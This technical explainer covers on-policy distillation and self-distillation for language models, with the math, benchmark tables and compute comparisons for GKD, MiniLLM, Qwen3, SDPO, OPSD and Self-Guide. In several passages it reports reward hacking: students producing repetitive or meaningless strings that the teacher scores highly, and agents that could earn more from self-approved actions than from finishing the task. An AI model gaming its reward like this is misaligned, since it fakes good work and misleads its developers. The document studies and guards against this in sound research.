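Two papers from June 2023 applied the idea to modern language models. One, *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), introduced generalized knowledge distillation (GKD). At each training step, GKD uses either the student's own outputs or a fixed collection of texts, in proportions the developer sets. It then reduces the distance between the teacher's and the student's next-token distributions at every position. The developer can measure this distance with forward KL, reverse KL or a mixture of the two.

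The students were T5 models with 77, 250 and 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. When the students trained only on text they had generated, they improved 2.1 times as much as with older distillation methods in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in school mathematics. The smallest student, trained on 5% of the news articles in the summarization dataset and no human-written summaries, did better than students that older methods had trained on all the articles and summaries.

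GKD compares the two models at each position and doesn't account for how the student's choice of token affects the text that follows. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead minimizes the reverse KL between the models' distributions over complete answers, so a token's score also depends on the probability the teacher assigns to everything after it. This is more faithful to the goal but noisier, and it favours short answers.

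Gu and colleagues needed three fixes to train a student on a teacher's scores of its own attempts. They computed the immediate part of each score exactly, adjusted the rest for length, and drew tokens from a mixture of 80% student and 20% teacher. With all three, a student with about 125 million parameters scored 24.6 on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers. It scored 14.7 without the length adjustment and 20.4 when the tokens came only from the student. In those two runs, the student learned to write short, repetitive or meaningless strings to which the teacher assigned high probability.

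The same study offers direct evidence that errors compound. With the older methods, the error from the student continuing its own text kept growing as answers got longer, while with MiniLLM it stopped growing after about 150 tokens. But these were tiny models writing short answers, and a reasoning model's attempt can be 200 times as long.

Both methods start from a student that has already been fine-tuned. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the student's text must be good enough for the teacher's feedback to be useful.

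### The loss for each token

The version most developers use today combines MiniLLM's reverse KL with GKD's simpler treatment of later text. Write $c_t$ for the problem together with the tokens before position $t$. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a whole answer is again a sum over positions:

$$\ln\frac{S(y\mid x)}{T(y\mid x)}=\sum_t \ln\frac{S(y_t\mid c_t)}{T(y_t\mid c_t)}$$

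Averaging this over the student's attempts gives the reverse KL between complete answers. It equals the sum of the reverse KLs at the positions the student reaches:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim S}\Big[\sum_t D_t\Big],\qquad D_t=\sum_k S(k\mid c_t)\,\ln\frac{S(k\mid c_t)}{T(k\mid c_t)}$$

Training changes the student's probabilities $S$ and leaves the teacher's alone. For a fixed $c_t$, the gradient has two parts:

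$$\nabla D_t=\sum_k \nabla S(k\mid c_t)\,\ln\frac{S(k\mid c_t)}{T(k\mid c_t)}+\sum_k \nabla S(k\mid c_t)$$

The last sum is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. In the other sum, $S\,\nabla\ln S$ can replace $\nabla S$, as in the derivation of the policy gradient. The result is an average over tokens that the student samples:

$$-\nabla D_t=\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim S}\big[A_t\,\nabla\ln S(y_t\mid c_t)\big],\qquad A_t=\ln\frac{T(y_t\mid c_t)}{S(y_t\mid c_t)}$$

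This is a policy gradient in which each token's advantage is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. The advantage is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative when it assigns a lower one.

Developers can therefore reuse their reinforcement learning software. The software samples the student's attempts as usual, the teacher computes its probabilities for the same tokens, and the difference between the teacher's and student's log probabilities replaces the verifier's reward. Thinking Machines notes that if the software already includes a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, replacing that model with the teacher can take as little as a one-line change.

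Holding $c_t$ fixed leaves out the effect of each token on later positions. The company also tried attributing some of the later disagreement to earlier tokens, but found no improvement.

Suppose a student has to find the area of a rectangle measuring 4 by 7, and it begins by writing "4 + 7":

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | $\ln 1 = 0$ |
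| + | 0.50 | 0.05 | $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$ |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.95 | $\ln 1 = 0$ |

In "4 + 7", the teacher penalizes only the plus sign. It doesn't penalize the 7, because it would also assign 7 a high probability after "4 +". Under GRPO, all three tokens would get the same advantage of −0.58 if this were one of six failed attempts out of eight.

In a similar real example, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as an arithmetic problem. A 235-billion-parameter teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but it didn't penalize the wrong final answer because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

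However, a teacher that judges each token given the preceding text may hardly penalize repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, most language models assign a high probability to its appearing again. The repetitive strings in the MiniLLM experiments show that a student can score well without writing anything sensible. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a student that matches the teacher everywhere must behave like it, but that argument doesn't cover a student that has not yet reached a perfect match.

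### How many of the teacher's probabilities to use

The plus sign's advantage of −2.30 tells the student to write "+" less often in this situation, but not what to write instead. Suppose the full distributions at that position are:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage if sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| × | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 |
| − | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 |

The average advantage, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −1.10, the negative of the reverse KL at this position. A single sampled token gives one of the three values in the last column, so the estimate is right on average but noisy.

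When the update makes "+" less probable, it raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the student's own probabilities. The multiplication sign benefits most here, because the student already gave it 30%. If the student had given it 0.01%, nearly all of the benefit would have gone to other tokens, as Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, also warns. Using more of the teacher's distribution avoids this, at the price of more memory and data transfer. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and an attempt of 10,000:

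| Version | Teacher probabilities per attempt | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 10,000 | Noisy, and silent about alternatives |
| Top 32 tokens at each position | 320,000 | Loses detail about all other tokens |
| Full vocabulary | 1.5 billion | Very expensive to store and send |

If the loss adds up $S\ln(S/T)$ over only the teacher's top few tokens, the student can lower it by moving probability to tokens that aren't on the list. The loss is lowest when the student gives each listed token $1/e$, or about 37%, of the teacher's probability. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds $T-S$ for each listed token, which moves the minimum to $S=T$. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which uses forward KL, instead pools all the remaining tokens into a single "other" category.

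Using only a short list of top tokens seems to lose little. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that the tokens on both models' top lists held 97% to 99% of the probability in successful runs with students of about 1.5 billion parameters. Training on those shared tokens alone worked as well as training on the full top list. The sampled-token version has still been the most common because it is the simplest and fits existing software.

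### What the method requires

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. These are available from any model with published weights, but not from a service that returns only finished answers.

Comparing the two models' probabilities token by token also requires them to divide text into tokens in the same way. If the student splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and the teacher splits it into "unbeliev" and "able", only "able" covers the same letters in both. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) has the teacher re-tokenize the student's text, then uses the teacher's probabilities only for tokens that start and end at the same letters in both models. The other tokens get an advantage of zero.

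The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model that specialises in mathematical proofs. One student with a different tokenizer, Intern-S2-Preview, improved from 34.0 to 55.2 points on a test of proof writing. Developers can therefore work around mismatched tokenizers. The teacher's much longer answers caused more trouble in this case. Students began to imitate the length and ran into their own limits, until the team added a penalty for drifting from their starting points.

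Finally, the student must already give some probability to what the teacher would do, because it can't learn the value of a token it never samples. Thinking Machines and the Qwen team therefore both fine-tuned their students on written solutions first. Li and colleagues report that even then, a teacher with higher test scores sometimes fails to improve the student.

### Two experiments with 8-billion-parameter models

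The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by a team at Alibaba, made the method popular. The team trained its largest Qwen3 models in four stages, including two of reinforcement learning, and used two of these models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, as teachers for six smaller ones. Each smaller model first trained on text from the teachers. It then wrote its own answers, and the team trained it to bring its token probabilities on those answers closer to a teacher's.

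For the 8-billion-parameter model, the team compared this second step with reinforcement learning from the same starting point:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' written answers only | 55.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced the better model with a tenth of the computing time. The gap on AIME is two problems out of 30, averaged over 64 attempts at each, so it is unlikely to be sampling noise. On graduate-level science the gap is only 2 points. The table has one result for each method, and a better reinforcement learning recipe might have closed part of the gap, as later recipes did for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment. The student also scored lower than both of the models that might have been its teacher, which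 scored 81.4% and 85.7% on the same AIME.

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with public tools. It started from a Qwen3-8B-Base model that it had fine-tuned, which scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using around 77,000 prompts with four attempts at each. Fine-tuning alone would have needed an estimated 2 million prompts in total to reach the same score.

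| Training | Teacher's operations | Student's operations |
|---|---|---|
| First 400,000 solutions, to 60% | $8.5\times10^{20}$ | $3.8\times10^{20}$ |
| More fine-tuning, to an estimated 70% | $3.4\times10^{21}$ | $1.5\times10^{21}$ |
| On-policy distillation, to 70% | $8.4\times10^{19}$ | $8.2\times10^{19}$ |

The company's claim that on-policy distillation takes 9 to 30 times less compute than fine-tuning comes from these figures. On-policy distillation takes $1.66\times10^{20}$ operations for both models together. If the teacher's solutions already exist, fine-tuning takes only the student's $1.5\times10^{21}$ operations, which is 9 times as many. If the teacher still has to generate them, the total is $4.9\times10^{21}$ operations, or about 30 times as many.

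The teacher in the last row uses so little compute because it only grades attempts that the small student has generated. Generating a solution is slow because a model has to produce the tokens one after another, but it can compute probabilities for an existing text in a single pass. The teacher's grades also let the student learn from the beginning of an attempt, whereas a verifier needs a finished answer.

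### What the cost figures leave out

The 9- and 30-fold savings apply only to the step from 60% to 70%. The middle row lists about four times as many operations as the top row, which matches the 1.6 million prompts that would follow the first 400,000. But on-policy distillation also depended on those first 400,000 solutions. Counting them in both routes reduces the saving to about 3.5-fold if the solutions are free and about 4.4-fold if the developer has to generate them. These savings are still substantial, but they are extrapolated, because nobody ran the longer fine-tuning.

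A larger omission is the compute used to make the teacher. Thinking Machines based its estimates on a 32-billion-parameter teacher but used the finished Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. That teacher was the same size as the student, and Alibaba had made it by distilling larger models. The replication shows that the method transfers ability with little compute, but it didn't produce an ability that was new at this size, since anyone could have downloaded the teacher.

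In the company's other experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B-Base learned by distillation in under 10 steps what reinforcement learning had taken 70 to find. The distillation added only 1% or 2% to the compute, but it couldn't have happened without the reinforcement learning. That extra compute is wasted if only one model is needed, but for ten students that need the same skill, one reinforcement learning run and ten distillations would take 1.1 to 1.2 times the compute of a single reinforcement learning run, instead of ten times.

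Thinking Machines suggests this is because reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for strategies, while distillation only has to teach the one that worked. The company also trained the student on a single mathematics prompt for 20 steps, with 256 attempts per step, and the student came close to the teacher's AIME score. Reinforcement learning on one prompt often leads a model to memorise the answer, but here each attempt took the student through different text, and the teacher's probabilities at each point gave the student information about how the teacher works in general.

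A similar calculation applies to Qwen3, where on-policy distillation saved about 16,000 GPU hours for the 8-billion-parameter student. If post-training a teacher took as many GPU hours as DeepSeek's large reasoning model (147,000) and the teacher had no other use, it would take nine or ten such students to save that many hours. (The two companies' GPU hours aren't strictly comparable.) Alibaba wanted its large models anyway, so using them as teachers took little extra compute. A company that needs one small model for an unusual task, and can't find a suitable teacher, would have to train a teacher for that one student if it wanted to use distillation.

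*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate most of the compute that distillation required, including the teacher's training. A variant of on-policy distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B from 10% to over 41% on AIME 2024 in 150 updates. GRPO raised the same model to about 25% in 150 updates and 35% in 240. However, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on the task with 105 steps of GRPO. If the compute per update is roughly proportional to model size, those steps took as much compute as nearly 500 updates of the small model. With the teacher's training included, distillation took more than two and a half times as much compute as the 240-update GRPO run. It also reached a higher score, so the teacher's training wasn't wasted, but comparing 150 updates with 240 is misleading for anyone who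 has to train the teacher.

The savings therefore apply when a suitable teacher already exists or will serve several students. If no such teacher exists, developers still need reinforcement learning and must choose whether to run it on the small model or a larger one.

### Merging several specialist teachers

Large developers also use on-policy distillation for purposes other than shrinking models. For example, according to Zhang, Zhipu AI uses it in training GLM-5 to prevent later stages of training from erasing what the model learned in earlier ones, with an earlier version of the model as the teacher.

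Xiaomi uses on-policy distillation to combine specialist models. Reinforcement learning needs a different setup in each field. A mathematics problem needs an answer checker, while a programming task needs a safe environment in which to run code. Training on every field at once can improve a model in one field and make it worse in another. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an alternative called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developers make several copies of one fine-tuned model and train each by reinforcement learning in its own field. These specialists then teach another copy of the fine-tuned model, with each teacher grading the student's attempts at problems in its field.

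Ma and colleagues compared this with other ways of combining skills, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The last column gives the share of the specialists' improvement that the combined model kept, averaged over mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. (It also takes in a second test of instruction following, IFEval.)

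| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified (software) | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4% | 54.5% | 42.7% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Specialist in each field | 54.8% | 63.7% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, all fields together | 52.7% | 63.8% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning, one field after another | 48.5% | 61.9% | 77.1% | 47.8% | 78% |
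| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 51.6% | 63.4% | 81.0% | 45.8% | 82% |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 49.4% | 64.0% | 78.2% | 48.8% | 86% |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 51.5% | 65.3% | 77.9% | 50.4% | 94% |

Multi-teacher distillation kept the most overall and was the only method to keep more than 90% in every field. Its overall lead over ordinary reinforcement learning is modest, and the two are practically level in mathematics. Most of the lead comes from software engineering, where the 1.6-point difference amounts to eight tasks out of 500.

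The new method also needed far fewer samples than the joint reinforcement learning run. It came close to the specialists' level after about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while the joint run needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each field. These counts again leave out the training of the specialists, each of which needed its own reinforcement learning run, so the experiment doesn't establish that the method uses less compute in total.

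Separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, with different settings, and a failed run in one field doesn't damage the others. The specialists and the student all start from the same fine-tuned model, so their probabilities are similar at first, which keeps training stable. The final merging adds little delay because a separate server scores each finished attempt while the student is still writing others. Ma and colleagues could hardly measure any extra time.

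The approach also works for much larger models. MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters, and merging raised its AIME 2025 score from 89.3% to 94.1%, just above the mathematics teacher's 93.9%. Its software engineering score rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, just below the 74.2% of the teacher for that field. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model with twelve specialist teachers. Each prompt goes to only one teacher, so adding teachers doesn't increase the amount of scoring, but the developers still have to keep all twelve available.

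Training a student only to match its teachers does little to push it beyond them. For the later MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi therefore calculated each token's advantage with an added reward for the outcome of the whole attempt, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). It also used a frozen copy of the student as a teacher on prompts where the specialist teachers would pull the student too far from what it already did well.

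## The case for improvement without a stronger teacher

Distillation needs a teacher that already has the skill, and there may be none for an unusual task or for a model that is already the best of its kind. Supporters of self-improvement point out that recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. A model that fails to solve a programming problem may still understand the error message or follow a solution it is shown. If training can use this hindsight, a small model can get detailed feedback without a stronger teacher.

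### Tokens, steps and turns

Detailed feedback scores the separate actions in an attempt. An action can be a single token, the smallest unit, or a reasoning step, such as a line of algebra or a paragraph. For an agent, a model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line, the natural unit is a turn, in which the model issues one command and reads the result.

Token scores are the most precise, but few tokens matter much by themselves. Steps and turns are easier to judge because each one is an attempt to achieve something.

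### Training on verified successes

The simplest method uses only pass-or-fail feedback. The model attempts many problems, a verifier discards the failed attempts, and developers fine-tune the model on the rest. STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner", 2022) repeats this cycle with the improved model. It can also give the model the correct answer as a hint and keep the reasoning that leads to it. ReST (2023) uses a similar loop.

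Salas (2026) gives a recent example. *Governance Records as Supervision* tested Qwen3-14B, which can either reason at length or answer directly, on replanning the stacking of toy blocks after something had changed. In reasoning mode, the model found plans that an independent checking program accepted for 24 of 32 practice cases. Salas then fine-tuned the same model on those 24 plans to answer directly. On 80 new cases, the number of correct direct answers rose from 1 to 57. Reasoning mode got 30 correct and used about 86 times as many tokens. Eight more training runs with different random seeds gave between 45 and 70 correct answers.

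It is less clear how much the verifier contributes. In an initial comparison, training on plans chosen by the verifier produced 102 correct answers out of 160, compared with 69 for plans chosen by the model itself. But over eight repetitions, the verifier's choices were clearly better twice and clearly worse once, with no clear difference in the other five. Guha and colleagues similarly found no clear benefit from removing wrong solutions.

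Fine-tuning a weak model on its own successes can work better than reinforcement learning. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three text-based agent tasks. Fine-tuning raised the average success rate from 23.1% to 26.1%, while reinforcement learning with PPO lowered it to 22.3%, mainly because of one task.

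The method wastes a lot of information, though. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time learns from one attempt in ten, and it learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Like GRPO, the method also reinforces the false starts in successful attempts.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A developer can measure the value of a step with nothing but the model and a verifier. Write $V(s)$ for the chance that the model succeeds if it continues from situation $s$. A reasoning step that leads from $s$ to $s'$ has the advantage

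$$A = V(s') - V(s)$$

The software estimates a step's advantage by having the model finish the attempt several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then checking the answers. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed from before the step and 1 of 8 from after it, the advantage is $0.125 - 0.75 = -0.625$, so the step was probably a serious mistake.

Suppose this was the second of four steps in an attempt that ended with a wrong answer:

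| Step | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |

The advantages add up to −0.75, which is the final reward of 0 minus the chance of success at the start. GRPO would spread the blame evenly over all four steps, whereas here most of it falls on step 2.

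The drawback is that the continuations take many more tokens than the attempt itself, about 84 times as many if the attempt has 20 steps of equal length and the software samples 8 continuations from the start of each. Eight are also too few to detect small mistakes. The estimate of −0.625 has a standard error of about 0.19, which is precise enough for an effect that large. But for a step that lowers the chance of success from 75% to 65%, reaching a standard error of 0.05 would take about 170 continuations from before the step and 170 from after it. For agents, the software must also be able to restore the environment to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible on a live website.

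VinePPO, a 2024 method, accepts this cost and estimates values by sampling. Most other methods look for something cheaper.

### Process reward models

A process reward model is a separate model that learns to score each step, so that training doesn't need fresh continuations every time. Its training data can come from people who mark steps as right or wrong, which is expensive, or from continuations sampled once in advance.

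DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for reasoning, whether they scored steps or whole answers. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that during large-scale reinforcement learning, the model finds ways to get high scores without doing better work (reward hacking), and that retraining the reward model takes a lot of compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek did use learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, which no program can check. However, it added the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

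Later work has tried to make process rewards easier to produce and harder to exploit. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe several examples in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*. AgentPRM (2025) scores an agent's actions by how promising the resulting situation is and how much progress they make. Cui and colleagues derive step rewards from attempts and their final results, so nobody has to label the steps. But Wang and colleagues warn that a separate scorer still adds overhead and can become unreliable as the model's behaviour moves away from what the scorer was trained on.

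### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward hacking raises the question of which extra rewards are safe to add. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell answered it in 1999 with potential-based shaping. A developer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every situation. For an action that leads from $s$ to $s'$, the extra reward is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

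Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. For language models it is usually 1, in which case the intermediate potentials cancel and the extra rewards over an attempt add up to $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$. All attempts at a problem start from the same situation. If every possible ending also has a potential of zero, every attempt gets the same total bonus, so the policy that was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward not of this form will change the best policy in some environment.

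The step-level advantage fits this rule. If the potential is the model's chance of success, the step in the example gets an extra reward of $0.125 - 0.75 = -0.625$.

A flat bonus of 0.1 for every useful-looking action can reward an agent more for failing than for solving the task. The agent could earn 3 points from 30 such actions that lead nowhere, while solving the task earns only 1.

GRPO gives each attempt a single score. If a developer adds up potential-based rewards over the whole attempt, every attempt in the group gets the same bonus, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Such rewards can only help if the algorithm uses them action by action.

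### SDPO: rereading the attempt with the error message

Self-distillation gets its scores from the model being trained, so it needs neither continuations nor a separate reward model. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a version called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). It works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the environment returns feedback on each, such as an error message or the input on which a program failed.
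2. The software writes a new prompt that contains the problem and the feedback. If another attempt in the group succeeded, the prompt includes that one as a correct solution.
3. The model processes its original attempt again after this longer prompt. It writes nothing new, and the software only records the probability it now gives to each token.
4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the feedback, towards these revised ones.

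The update has the same form as in on-policy distillation, but the teacher is the model itself with the feedback $f$ in its prompt:

$$A_t=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and it wrote a range ending at $n+1$, which includes $n$. The feedback was "Don't include n." When the model reread its answer with this feedback, it located the mistake without seeing a corrected version. The probabilities it assigned to its answer fell sharply at the end of the range and barely changed elsewhere.

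This takes little extra compute, since the model only reprocesses its attempt. But the teacher can't change too quickly. When the teacher was always the latest version of the model, training eventually diverged, and the best score on a programming test was 36.1%. The best score was 49.3% with a slow-moving average of recent versions as the teacher, and 48.8% with the original model as a fixed teacher.

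### What SDPO gained

The main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO, a difference of about ten problems between the two methods, averaged over three runs. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. However, training used the problems' public tests, a random half of the private tests that decided the score. The result is therefore better evidence of how fast each method learns a given set of problems than of how well the model would do on new ones. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) repeated the comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* and found a similar gap, with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO.

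Hübotter and colleagues also separated the effect of the feedback from the effect of scoring each token. SDPO still beat GRPO when they averaged its token scores into one score per attempt, so the error messages help even when every token in an attempt gets the same score. Scoring tokens separately worked even better. After 60 steps, the model reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with its own correct solutions alone, and 48.3% with both.

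SDPO was also compared with fine-tuning on successes, in which the model wrote new answers with the feedback in view and was trained on the ones that passed. Fine-tuning used twice as many generated answers and reached 42.7%, six points below SDPO.

SDPO can also work when the environment returns only pass or fail, because it can still show the model a successful attempt from the same group. On four sets of science questions and one of tool use, it averaged about 70% across Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct after five hours of training, compared with 67% for GRPO. Over two thirds of that gain comes from Olmo on chemistry, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO scored higher on biology with both models.

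Answers after SDPO training were less than a third as long as those after GRPO. On one chemistry question, the GRPO-trained model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times and repeated the same calculation four times before giving the wrong option. The SDPO-trained model answered correctly in 764 tokens.

Another experiment trained the model on one hard problem at a time. GRPO can't start learning until an attempt succeeds, but SDPO can use the error message from the first failure. On nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53% of the time, compared with 42% for repeated sampling and 36% for keeping the feedback in a long conversation. For most of these problems, the model had no measurable success at first even with the feedback in its prompt, so learning from feedback helped before the model could produce a correct answer. Nine problems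 is a small sample, however, and it excludes those that no method solved.

SDPO's advantage over GRPO shrinks as the model gets smaller. In the Qwen3 family, it was large at 8 billion parameters and slight for the smaller models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues think small models don't use the information in their prompts well enough to find their own mistakes. For Qwen3-0.6B, a mixture of 90% GRPO and 10% SDPO worked much better than SDPO alone, while for the 8B model the mixture did slightly worse than SDPO alone.

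### OPSD: rereading the attempt with a solution

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which uses a copy of the model as the teacher and gives it a full worked solution. The teacher is instructed to understand the solution and then solve the problem in its own way, but it never writes an answer. The software uses the prompt only to obtain the teacher's probabilities for the student's text.

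The team trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems. The student made one attempt per problem, and the software cut it off after 1,024 tokens. The GRPO runs used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. These are average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament:

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on the solutions | GRPO, best score | OPSD, after 100 steps | OPSD, best score |
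|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

The "best" columns overstate both methods' results, because the team chose those checkpoints on the test questions. After a fixed 100 steps, OPSD was slightly behind GRPO's best at 4 and 8 billion parameters, so it was about as good as GRPO at those sizes while generating far less text. The gain is much larger at 1.7 billion than at the other sizes, the opposite of the pattern with SDPO. One reason is that GRPO barely worked at 1.7 billion. Within 100 steps, more than half of its batches gave no training signal. A worked solution may also be easier for a small model to use than an error message, though neither team tested this.

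On AIME 2025, forward KL raised the 1.7B model's score from 36.7% to 41.1% after 100 steps, while reverse KL, the usual choice for on-policy distillation, lowered it to 35.0%. Zhao and colleagues also found that the teacher's and student's predictions differed more on stylistic words, such as those that connect one thought to the next, than on the mathematics. They capped the contribution of each possible token so that style didn't dominate, which kept training from collapsing.

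OPSD still depends partly on a stronger teacher, because a more powerful model wrote the solutions in its training data. The student doesn't need access to that model during training, but someone must already have solved the problems well. Textbook solutions might work instead, but the experiments didn't include them.

### A better teacher can still give bad advice

It seems obvious that moving a model towards a better version of itself should improve it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this isn't guaranteed. Their counterexample involves three possible answers, which they call excellent, mediocre and bad. The numbers below illustrate the effect with one small, idealised update of each kind:

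| | Excellent (reward 1) | Mediocre (reward 0.5) | Bad (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Teacher | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.51 |
| Student after a reverse KL step | 14% | 48% | 38% | 0.38 |
| Student after a forward KL step | 14% | 54% | 32% | 0.41 |

The teacher is better on average but almost never gives the mediocre answer. Reverse KL therefore penalises the student heavily for that answer, and much of the freed probability goes to the bad one. A student that could match the teacher exactly would eventually reach its level, but it may get worse first. Forward KL moves the student in a straight line towards the teacher, so its average reward rises immediately.

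This problem affects SDPO, which uses reverse KL or a symmetric mixture of forward and reverse KL, but not Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, which use forward KL.

Agrawal and colleagues also criticise SDPO and OPSD for ignoring how a token affects later text, as most on-policy distillation does. Their own method, DistIL, uses the forward direction and also passes later disagreement back to earlier tokens. In a test on materials science questions, it did better than a version that didn't pass disagreement back. Thinking Machines had found no benefit from a similar idea, so the benefit may depend on the task.

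They also tested all these methods on 738 mathematics problems so hard that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed them in 512 attempts. The teacher copies saw the correct solutions. On AIME 2025, the results were:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.3% | 66.9% |
| GRPO | 50.3% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 43.1% | 65.3% |
| SDPO | 49.6% | 68.3% |
| OPSD | 51.5% | 69.7% |
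| DistIL | 55.3% | 71.1% |

GRPO learned nothing from problems where every attempt failed, but self-distillation could still learn from them. However, SDPO didn't help the smaller model. Most of the gains amount to at most about one problem in 30.

### Rewards for an agent's actions

Credit assignment is harder for agents, because a task can take dozens of turns and usually ends with a single pass or fail. In Self-Guide, the method from Wang and colleagues, the agent writes a short assessment of its own latest step before each action, labels it positive, neutral or negative, and reads this assessment when it chooses what to do next. Later in training, the labels also become rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1, which the software adds to the final result of the task.

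The team tested the method on household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). These are the average success rates over the three:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with written assessments | GRPO with assessments that also count as rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1% | 59.9% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.6% | 77.1% | 80.0% |
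| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.1% | 80.4% | 83.7% |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of about 8% for the 4B model, and the smallest model gained the most. But 60% to 75% of each gain came from the written assessments alone, so having the agent assess its progress before each action helped more than the denser reward did.

These rewards aren't potential-based. An ALFWorld episode can last 50 turns, so an agent that approved of every action could collect 5 points, five times the reward for finishing the task. Wang and colleagues therefore turn the extra reward on only after 40 training steps and phase it out towards the end. On WebShop, the 1.7B model reached 56.3% with the full schedule and 53.2% without the final phase-out. When the rewards counted from the start, it reached only 39.7%, below the 49.2% it got without them.

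Self-Guide also sums its step rewards, so every token in an attempt still gets the same advantage. The denser reward helps by separating attempts that would otherwise have tied, but it doesn't identify which action was the mistake.

Other recent methods give each step or turn its own credit. GiGPO (2025) compares actions from different attempts in the same situation, which gives step-level scores without generating extra continuations. SALT (2026) combines the attempts into a graph and derives step-level advantages from it. HCAPO (2026) uses the language model to review a finished attempt and revise its estimate of each step's value.

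### Can a weak model judge its own actions?

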